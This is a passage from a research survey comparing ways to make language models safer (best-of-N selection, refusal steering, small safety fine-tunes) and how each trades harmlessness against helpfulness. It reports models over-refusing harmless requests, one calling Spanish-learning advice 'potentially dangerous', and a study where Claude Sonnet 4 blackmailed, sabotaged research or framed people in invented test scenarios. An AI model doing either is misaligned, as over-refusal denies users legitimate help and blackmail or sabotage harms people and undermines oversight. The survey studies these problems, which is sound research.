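| Best of 200, harm limit | 7.51 | 60.1% |
| Best of 500, harm limit | 7.78 | 65.7% |
| Beaver-7B, one answer | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| Best of 200, penalty | 6.61 | 85.8% |
| Best of 200, harm limit | 9.01 | 97.8% |

For Alpaca-7B, the penalty rule raised safety by 25 points but lowered helpfulness, an extreme version of the usual gap. With the same number of draws, the limit rule raised both scores, and raised safety more than the penalty rule did. Ji and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps favoring extra safety in answers that are already safe, which reduces helpfulness. With the limit rule, Beaver-7B's helpfulness score rose by about twice its spread across single answers, so it hardly lagged behind safety. Whether there was a gap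 depended largely on how the rule weighed the two goals.

The same models selected and scored the answers, so both gains are probably too high. It also means that if any answer had been under the harm limit, the rule would have picked one and the scorer would have rated it safe. So for about a third of the requests, none of Alpaca-7B's 500 answers passed. Since 29.5% of answers were safe on average, that could happen only if p was far lower for some requests than for others.

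In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) drew twenty answers from small instruction-tuned models and chose the one with the highest r − λc, where r is predicted helpfulness, c is predicted harm and λ is the weight given to harm. They then scored the chosen answers with different models from those used to select them. With λ at zero, the chosen answers were very harmful. Raising λ beyond the value needed to meet the safety target reduced helpfulness and made the answers only slightly safer. For one model, no value of λ could meet the strictest target, because the twenty answers didn't include safe enough ones.

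The results depended heavily on the scorer. When GPT-4o-mini rated both qualities of each answer, its ratings barely changed as λ varied. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues concluded that the judge was merging the two qualities into one judgment of overall quality. Using a single judge to rate both qualities of the same answer may therefore understate the gap between them.

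Selection can also help after safety training. In *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a search guided by a preference model raised a trained model's safety score from 0.88 to 0.94, closing half the gap to a perfect score. The paper also reports gains in helpfulness.

Harmlessness would have a built-in advantage if it were easier for preference models to judge, but it is easier mainly when the choice is between a refusal and a harmful answer. In 2024, *RMB* tested how often preference models ranked the best answer above several worse ones. The top score was 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.68 for harmlessness, and most models did worse on harmlessness. This test includes choices between two harmless answers, where spotting the refusal isn't enough. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices on 78% of its harmlessness pairs, only slightly more than the 75% for helpfulness. On an older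 benchmark that only pairs refusals with harmful answers, they agreed 89% of the time.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Some ordinary tasks have a way to pick out correct answers that is as good as any refusal detector, so selection can raise correctness a great deal. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code that has tests, proofs written for a proof assistant (a program that checks each step), and numerical answers that have a key. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a 7B model solved 51.8% of easy and medium problems in one try, and for 89.9% at least one of sixteen answers was correct. A perfect checker choosing among the sixteen would therefore close 79% of the gap to 100%, about as much as RAIN did for harmlessness in LLaMA 30B.

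Real selectors achieve only part of the gain that a perfect checker would. One method closed 29% of the gap between majority voting and a perfect checker on harder geometry problems, and 13% on another hard set. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends measuring separately how often a correct answer appears and how often the selector picks it.

Better selectors make a large difference. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) drew 32 answers to each puzzle in a number game called Countdown. Where the draws included both right and wrong answers, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and a trained verifier 3.1%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had 113 preference models each choose among sixteen answers to problems in maths, coding and other subjects. The results correlated at 0.87 with the models'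 scores on the benchmark itself.

Drawing more answers doesn't make up for a weak selector. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), a preference model chose among answers to school maths problems. As the number of draws grew, its score for the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Even program tests have this weakness, since wrong programs sometimes pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these false passes limit accuracy however many programs the model writes.

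How much selection appears to improve helpfulness depends on how researchers measure helpfulness. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, picking the best of a suitably chosen number of answers is an optimal way to raise the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new answer. But a higher win rate doesn't guarantee that more answers are correct.

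Preference models learn from comparisons, so their scores can rank answers without showing whether any is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that on hard requests a system can therefore return the least bad of many unacceptable answers, and that the risk grows with the number of draws. They added a "none of these" option to the training data, and the resulting selector cut such failures by 70%. A system that rejects every draw can refuse a harmful request, but it has no answer to give to a maths problem.

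## Steering a model towards refusal

Unlike prompting and reranking, steering changes a model's internal workings while the model runs. It adds the steering vector to the activations at one or more layers, the successive stages of the model's computation.

To make a vector for refusal, researchers collect some requests that the model refuses and some that it answers. They record the activations at the end of each request, before the reply begins, and subtract one average from the other:

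v = (mean activations on refused requests) − (mean activations on answered requests)

Details peculiar to single requests mostly average out, while whatever sets the refused requests apart as a group remains. As the model runs, the researchers then replace its activations h with

h + r·v

where r is the strength of the push. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to make such a vector, and added it at every token. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, made do with 32 of each. The method involves no training, so it costs little more than running the model a few hundred times.

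Cheng and colleagues also traced how the effect of steering spreads through three small models. About a tenth of the connections between the models' parts carried 85% of the effect. When the researchers froze the attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, steering lost only about 9% of its performance. There are theoretical reasons to think that even such a narrow intervention impairs the model's other abilities.

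### Two theorems about steering

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves one bound on how much steering improves a model's behaviour score and another on how much it reduces helpfulness. The behaviour score, B, is the chance of an aligned answer minus the chance of a misaligned one. For harmful requests, the aligned answer is a refusal, so B is −1 for a model that always complies and +1 for one that always refuses. Helpfulness, P, is the chance of correctly answering a question unrelated to the steered behaviour.

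The first theorem puts a floor under the behaviour score:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

- B₀ is the score without steering.
- λ is how far the activations in the final layer move for each unit of r.
- Δ is the margin, the smallest gap between any aligned answer and any misaligned one along the direction of that movement.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse.

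The S-shaped curve is almost straight in the middle, so the floor rises roughly linearly for small pushes unless the model starts very close to −1. The proof uses the fact that a model picks each token with probability proportional to e raised to the token's score. The push raises every aligned answer's score by at least Δλr more than any misaligned answer's, so it multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλr).

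The second theorem puts a ceiling on helpfulness:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α(1 − ε)(1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)]

- P₀ is the chance of a correct answer without steering.
- σ² is the variance of the random shifts that the push gives to right and wrong answers.
- β is the typical size of those shifts for the question at hand, in units of σ.
- ε is the share of probability on unlikely tokens, which the proof ignores.
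- α measures how evenly the wrong answers divide into those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose to it.

This ceiling holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens considered in the proof. Because exponentials curve upwards, the wrong answers that gain on the correct one add more probability than the others lose. The ceiling falls with the square of r for small pushes, so it hardly moves at first.

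Suppose that Δλ = 1, B₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 0.6, and set the other constants to the simplest values (α = 1, ε = 0, λσβ = 1):

| Strength r | Behaviour score, at least | Share of aligned answers, at least | Chance of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 25% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.33 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 0.5 nearly doubles the share of aligned answers and lowers the upper bound on the share of correct answers by only three points. Increasing it from 0.5 to 1 adds about as many aligned answers but lowers the upper bound by another seven points.

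The example makes the theory look stronger than it is in two ways. First, the theorem uses Δλr, but the proof in the appendix gives Δλr/2, because converting odds back into B halves the exponent. With the halved term, the behaviour score is only guaranteed to reach 0.42 at r = 2, where the ceiling on correct answers has fallen to 0.33. Second, the proof defines α in a way that keeps it from exceeding 0.5. With α = 0.5, the ceiling starts at 0.75, above the true starting point of 0.60, and stays at or above 0.60 until r passes about 1.4, so the theorem doesn't prove any loss up to that point.

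The upper bound on helpfulness also doesn't prove that the loss is small, because helpfulness can fall quickly even when the bound falls slowly. Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering a model slightly improves harmlessness more than it reduces helpfulness, but that conclusion has to rest on their experiments.

### Why the theory contains no gain in helpfulness

In their theorems, Wolf and colleagues assume that adding the vector separates aligned answers from misaligned ones on harmful requests, which is reasonable, since they built the vector to do that. But on unrelated questions, they assume that it shifts right and wrong answers at random. Random shifts will help the correct answer on some questions, but the theory doesn't allow the vector to favour correct answers systematically. As the steering gets stronger, average accuracy on a multiple-choice exam falls to the level of guessing.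 The theory therefore can't explain why helpfulness gains less than harmlessness, because that difference is built into its assumptions.

The random-shift assumption has some support. The researchers measured how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely answers to exam questions, relative to the correct answer's score. The changes had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and their spread grew in proportion to r.

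The first theorem isn't specific to harm, however. If a vector separated correct answers from incorrect ones, the same formula would guarantee a rise in correctness, and harmlessness might shift randomly instead. In that respect, the theorems explain the gap by the method's aim, because they describe what happens to a behaviour that the vector targets and to one that it doesn't.

It is unclear whether anyone could build an effective steering vector for helpfulness. Refusals of very different requests begin with much the same words, so one steering direction can make all of them more likely. But if the answer to one exam question is A and the answer to the next is C, no fixed push towards particular words will get both right. If helpfulness vectors are weak for this reason, harmlessness scores rise more partly because refusing is an easy task.

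### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a base model, towards harmlessness and away from racism. To make the harmlessness vector, they paired refusals of harmful instructions with compliant answers, 128 pairs in all, and took the main direction along which the two kinds of response differed. The usual method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, but the base model answered both, so that comparison gave no direction that led to refusal.

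The researchers measured refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and helpfulness on exam questions in international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The behaviour score followed the predicted S-shape, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn it from negative to positive. The chance of a correct exam answer was highest near zero steering and fell as steering increased in either direction. The researchers describe the loss at 2.5 as "still not too great". Results from a coding test on the chat version of the model followed a similar curve.

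These curves fit partly because the researchers chose the constants to make them fit. The fitted values of Δλ ran from 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements of the margin gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so behaviour can improve faster than it guarantees, but the theory then leaves most of the observed speed unexplained. The smooth rise in refusals also doesn't test the theorem on individual requests. The model always picked its most likely token, so its answer to any one request switched abruptly from compliance to refusal. The S-shape came from averaging 100 requests that switched at different steering strengths.

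### When the push is too strong

Real models break down when the push is strong enough, although according to the first theorem the behaviour score should keep approaching +1 as the push grows. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two small models from the Qwen3 family. They took their direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, rather than from a difference of averages. They picked a feature that was active during a refusal. As they raised the strength, refusals of harmful requests rose to a peak and then fell to nearly zero.

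At the strength they chose for their main results, the larger model, Qwen3-4B, refused far more of everything. XSTest, one of their test sets, includes safe requests worded like dangerous ones. The last column uses d′, the measure of how well refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones, calculated from the refusal rates:

| Test set | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
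| XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% | 1.5 → 0.6 |
| Mixed set | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% | 3.1 → 2.0 |

Steering made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, yet a harmlessness score taken only from the harmful half of XSTest would show a gain of 26.5 points, or 84% of the headroom. The system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mostly lowered the threshold for refusing and had little consistent effect on d′, whereas steering lowered both. In the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, discrimination fell on two of the three test sets and held steady on XSTest.

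He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so some of the safe requests counted as refused may have received hedged answers. When they pushed Qwen3-4B along a randomly chosen feature, its refusals of harmful XSTest requests fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. They attribute this drop to general disruption, but it is hard to interpret because a keyword search can't distinguish a disrupted answer from a helpful one.

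*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a more recent theoretical explanation for the rise and fall. It analyses a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of words. As steering strength increases, the total probability of the target concept rises in an S-shape, much as in the first theorem of Wolf and colleagues. But the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls, until a few words have nearly all the probability. Words outside the target concept peak earlier, which leaves a middle range of strengths where steering works and the output is still varied. Because a refusal is a whole sentence, a model that can produce only a handful of words could no longer write one.

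### A general push towards refusing

If steering worked by making a model better at recognizing harm, the choice of refusals used to build the vector should matter. Joad and colleagues made eleven vectors from different kinds of request that a model might decline. Some requests were harmful, some were too vague to answer, some asked for things a language model can't do, and one set was harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

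The team then tried all eleven vectors on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and found nearly the same effect each time. As the steering strength increased, refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together towards 100%. A vector made from vague questions, which have no obvious connection to danger, increased refusals of dangerous requests about as much as one made from dangerous requests. This is strong evidence that a plain refusal vector makes refusing more common in general, and that the harmlessness score rises as a result.

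The choice of vector did change how the model refused. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Gemma-2-9B was steered with one set of features associated with refusing harmful content. It refused to give advice on learning Spanish and called the task "potentially dangerous". With another set, it replied that a language model can't personally learn anything. The effects were modest, with 8 and 7 out of 50 harmless requests refused, but random features of the same strength didn't produce them.

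Moderate steering towards refusal can reduce compliance with harmless requests about as much as compliance with harmful ones. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard refusal vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, and its full compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method, which optimises for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, raised full compliance with the harmless requests to 61.3% but cut harmful compliance only to 27.5%.

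### Steering only the harmful requests

A vector does less damage if the system adds it only when a request looks harmful. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early example of this approach. The team worked with versions of Llama-2-7B that they had fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. They used two vectors, each made from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. The first came from the fine-tuned model and was used to detect harmful requests. The second came from the fully tuned Llama-2-chat, and the system added it only when a request's activations lay far enough along the first.

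The finance model's rate of harmful answers fell from 38.4% to 0.0%, while its accuracy on finance tasks stayed at 92.9%. The other two models' rates also fell to zero, from over 30%, and their accuracy didn't change. Two prompts that urged the finance model to be safe left its rate of harmful answers above 20%.

The detector used the fine-tuned models' own activations, so these models could already recognise blunt harmful requests without training in refusal. They still needed a vector from a safety-trained model to act on this, which suggests that they lacked a dependable habit of refusing. The unchanged accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because labelling financial headlines or solving school maths problems has little in common with asking for help with a crime, and the gate would not be expected to open.

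Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the gate with a matrix W that computes a separate push for each request:

h + r·W·h

They fit W in two steps. First, they collect activations from many harmless requests and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. They restrict W to these directions, so that W·h is close to zero for anything resembling the harmless examples. Second, within that restriction, they fit W by least squares so that W·h is close to the ordinary refusal vector for harmful requests. Harmful requests then get the full push towards refusal and harmless ones get almost none, without a yes-or-no decision. The method can only work if the two groups already differ inside the model.

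The test attacks were 100 harmful questions disguised in seven ways. The comparison with the plain refusal vector, which pushes every request equally, shows how much the restriction matters:

| Model and steering | Attacks blocked | Safe XSTest requests answered | School maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Plain vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
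| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Plain vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |

The plain vector would score highest on any measure that counted only blocked attacks, but it made Llama refuse almost everything on XSTest. Qwen still answered most safe requests but could hardly do school maths, so the vector probably does other damage besides causing over-refusal.

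AlphaSteer removed nearly all of that loss of helpfulness, but it still produced one of the widest gaps between gains in the two scores. The share of attacks that Llama blocked rose by 44 points, while its average over four helpfulness tests went from 67.1 to 67.3. The method could not have raised helpfulness much, because its first step is to leave harmless requests as they are. Sheng and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters in their main comparison, and say that the method's effect on reasoning models is unknown.

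Selective steering also depends on how accurately the method identifies harmful requests. CAST, an older method in the same comparison, adds the vector when a request's activations resemble those of known harmful requests. It scored zero on both maths tests with all three models, apparently because it misclassified maths problems as attacks.

### Side effects and other targets

The measured damage to a model's ordinary abilities depends on the test. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that refusal steering raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. None of the paper's interventions did much harm to general knowledge or school maths, but its own lightweight steering methods lowered scores on coding and on using software tools. Someone who tested only general knowledge and maths would have concluded that steering did almost no damage.

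*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of side effects, covering five steering methods, three models and 17 datasets. The team steered one behaviour at a time and measured the root-mean-square change in everything else. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. The largest changes were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. A helpfulness score based on exam questions would miss nearly all of these changes.

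Steering can weaken refusal as well as strengthen it. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that it sometimes weakens refusal unintentionally when used to reduce over-refusal. The harmfulness experiments in *SteeringSafety* pushed models towards compliance, so they are only indirect evidence about the side effects of pushing models towards refusal.

Its experiments on made-up facts are more useful here because they steer towards something close to helpfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods raised accuracy on factual questions by half its starting value. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering had almost no effect on the same test. The plain refusal vector, by contrast, blocked at least 99% of attacks on all three models Sheng and colleagues tried. Steering towards helpfulness can therefore produce a real gain, which the theory of random shifts doesn't account for. But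 a direction that makes a model accurate seems much harder to find than one that makes it refuse.

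## Fine-tuning on a few hundred safety examples

A small fine-tune builds the new behaviour into the model's weights, so running the model takes no extra compute. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many safety examples it takes to make a model noticeably safer. They trained three base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples mixed in. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

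The safety examples started as questions in the red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction. For example, a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 also wrote a safe answer to each instruction, usually a refusal.

In a manual review, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 cut it substantially. Helpfulness hardly changed. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate stayed between 30.2% and 34.2%, with no trend as safety examples increased. With 300 comparisons per model, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so even the largest difference could be chance.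 Scores on three tests with answer keys varied by no more than a percentage point.

Nothing in the experiment was likely to raise helpfulness, so the gap between the harmlessness and helpfulness gains, which looks widest here, doesn't show that helpfulness is harder to teach. Every version of the model was trained on the same 20,000 ordinary instructions, and only the number of safety examples changed. Bianchi and colleagues were testing whether safety training makes a model less helpful, and the flat helpfulness score is good evidence that it doesn't.

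Adding 500 ordinary examples instead would also have been an unfair comparison, because the training data already had 20,000 like them and almost nothing like the 500 refusals. A better test would start from the base model and add 500 examples of one kind or the other. LIMA, a 2023 experiment with a thousand general examples, suggests that the first few ordinary examples also help a great deal.

Training on ordinary instructions probably also caused part of the problem that the refusal examples fixed. The researchers argue that a model trained only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too, much as URIAL's question-and-answer markers made base models both more useful and less safe.

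### Signs of surface learning

If the models had learned a general idea of harm, the wording of the safety examples should have mattered less. Models trained on the original questions followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded versions, although the topics were the same. The question-trained models were still safer than the model trained without safety examples, so the training partly carried over to instructions.

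With 2,000 safety examples in its fine-tuning data, the model refused more than half of 50 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts from an early version of XSTest. The researchers suspected that the training data needed more safe prompts like these.

The models' stated opinions also did not match their behaviour. They tended to disagree when asked whether violence against women was a migrants' issue, but they would write an argument for that claim when told to. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe opinions. This suggests it had already learned something about what is objectionable, although "No, I don't think" may be a likely reply to any question that begins "Do you think that".

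The researchers had trained their harmfulness scorer only on conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it marked ordinary helpful answers as harmful. It could therefore give a model a better score just for being less forthcoming. They retrained it with 2,000 helpful examples marked as harmless. The retrained scorer rated the ordinary answers correctly, and harmfulness scores still fell as the number of safety examples increased. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same trend, so the safety gain doesn't depend on the faulty scorer.

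### Explanations without the refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, went back to the same safety data with newer base models. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 of the safety examples, after splitting every safe answer into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for it. These were the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety answers in training | Blunt harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered in four tougher tests | Safe XSTest requests answered |
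|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3% | 25% | 48% |
| Refusal and reason | 2% | 21% | 39% |
| Reason only | 2% | 20% | 71% |

The three models would get nearly the same harmlessness score on the blunt requests, but the one trained only on reasons answered far more of the safe requests. On another set of blunt requests, it complied a little more often than the model trained on both parts, 6% against 2%. It still separated harmful requests from safe ones better, with refusal rates that give a d′ of 2.1 to 2.6, against about 1.8 for the model trained on both parts. Training on reasons that named the requested act gave still better results, with 80% of the safe requests answered.

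The model seems to have linked the stock refusal to particular words. In one version, Kim and Kim added it only to training answers for requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of safe requests containing that word, down from 88%, while its answers to those about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. But the apology itself may not be the main cause. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of safe XSTest requests answered from 71% to 44%, so any fixed opening may lead the model to treat requests alike.

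In the prompting experiments on Llama-2, an explicit refusal in URIAL's example raised the safety score. Kim and Kim tried a similar prompt on Llama-3.1-8B with and without the refusals. Removing the refusals raised compliance with harmful requests by only two or three points, but the model answered 81% of safe XSTest requests, up from 52%.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The training that makes them good at mathematics and coding can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, did so for 60.4%.

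*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) tries to fix this with 1,000 examples. The team collected about 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy, and it generated a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. The team kept only examples with full marks, then selected a varied set of 1,000 from them.

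They fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The safety score is the percentage of safe answers on four sets of harmful requests, and the reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

| Model size | Safety | Raw gain in safety | Headroom closed | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 54.5 | 85% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
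| 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 47.9 | 88% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 38.9 | 88% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 31.1 | 88% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 27.7 | 88% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

The largest model gained only about half as many points as the smallest, but all the models closed nearly the same share of the gap between their starting score and the maximum. Differences in starting score therefore explain almost all of the variation in safety gains between these models. They can't explain why reasoning scores stayed flat, because those scores also had plenty of room to rise. The more obvious explanation is that all 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests.

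The safety scores depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues used a classifier for unsafe content, and it passed 88% of the 7B model's answers to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead asked a judge model whether the answer complied. By that measure, a 7B model trained on STAR-1 complied with 51% of such requests.

Small safety sets also work on much larger models. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the headroom on a group of alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic rejected any method that hurt a chosen set of general abilities, so the result is weak evidence of how much such training usually harms a model's general abilities.

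### What the training costs

Estimates of how much reasoning accuracy a model loses range from none to a large share. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with the same short thought and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the chat model it was built from. With 1,000 examples containing long chains of thought, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

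Fine-tuning on STAR-1 can also greatly reduce reasoning scores. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it on s1.1-7B, and reasoning scores fell by 17 points, compared with three for the 7B model in the original study. The later study used a different model and a learning rate five times higher. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

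Gentler training has the opposite result. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained only a small set of added weights in the newer Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 this way left the 4B model's reasoning score at about 74.5, but harmful answers fell only from 29.8% to 24.9% on average over three tests, or 17% of the headroom.

Safety training doesn't have to reduce reasoning this much. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B reword the flat refusals in its own style before they trained it on them. The loss in reasoning shrank from 39 points to 9, while the safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. When they kept the original weights fixed and trained only added ones on the reworded examples, reasoning didn't fall at all and safety reached 98.7%. Much of the damage apparently comes from training a model to imitate unfamiliar text, which has little to do with teaching it to avoid harm.

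When the same team trained on just ten examples, safety rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the source dataset, a gain of 81% to 97% of the headroom. A model can hardly learn what is harmful from ten examples, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. In and colleagues had found direct signs of this in 2025. Before any safety training, reasoning models could label requests as harmful or benign about as well as chat models could, but they still answered the harmful ones.

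But the ten examples mostly taught the model to refuse. It answered every safe XSTest request before the training and only 30% to 52% of them afterwards.

### Do reasons generalise better than refusals?

Reasoning models usually learn more from safety examples that include reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone, safety fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5B reasoning model and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8B one. Ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B reached 97.7% with answers alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included. This is probably partly because the examples need to look like what the model normally produces. If reasoning about a policy taught a deeper lesson about harm, the chat models should have benefited too.

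Training a reasoning model on plain refusals can fail to make it safer, or can make it safer but much worse at coding. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on refusals with an empty chain of thought. Attacks on one 7B model succeeded 63.3% of the time both before and after training. For Qwen3-14B, the attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, but its score on a coding test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

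Adding reasons solved most of this problem, even when the reasons were simple. A brief check against a fixed list of eight kinds of harm lowered attack success rates to between 2.7% and 7.3% on the four models, about as low as the best long chains of thought did. Unedited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was much worse, with attack success rates of 31% to 58%. It often rejected the harmful part of a request but then left unclear whether to go along with the surrounding story.

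In and colleagues separated the effect of a harm check from that of harmless examples. Their results for a 7B reasoning model were:

| Training examples | Harmful requests answered | Safe XSTest requests answered | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 99.6% | 72.6 |
| Plain refusals | 3.3% | 54.8% | 55.8 |
| Refusals after a harm check | 4.1% | 22.4% | 69.8 |
| The same, with 100 harmless examples | 17.1% | 69.6% | 69.5 |

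The harm check preserved the model's reasoning ability but made over-refusal much worse, because every training example ended in the verdict "harmful" and the model learned to give that verdict too. Adding harmless examples largely fixed this, but the model then answered more harmful requests. Its d′, a measure of how well it tells harmful requests from safe ones, was about 1.5, compared with 2.0 after training on plain refusals. For an 8B model, the two values were nearly equal, at 2.5 and 2.4. These rough figures combine different test sets, but they give no sign that the harm check made either model better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

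The evidence for including reasons in training is stronger when the test differs from the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, bare refusals held up worst in the tougher tests. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that ordinary refusal training fails against unfamiliar attacks and that training a model to reason from guidelines helps, though other methods still did better on some attacks. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), 5,000 examples of reasoning about policies raised safety from 76% to 96% on familiar kinds of request and from 31% to 86% on unfamiliar ones.

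The largest difference is in a test where a stock refusal helps little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

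A dataset about a tenth of the size, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, did equally well and gave better results on a broader alignment test. These datasets are far larger than a few hundred examples, and the explanations appeared in the answer shown to the user, with no hidden chain of thought. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

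## Retraining only the output layer

A fine-tune can change weights anywhere in a model, so a better safety score afterwards doesn't show how much of the model had to change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only a base model's output layer, the last step, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of the next token. The resulting model matched the fully tuned one on harmful requests, but recovered only 53% to 62% of what full tuning had added in school maths.

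### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities from its first training on raw text, and that later training, often called alignment, mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

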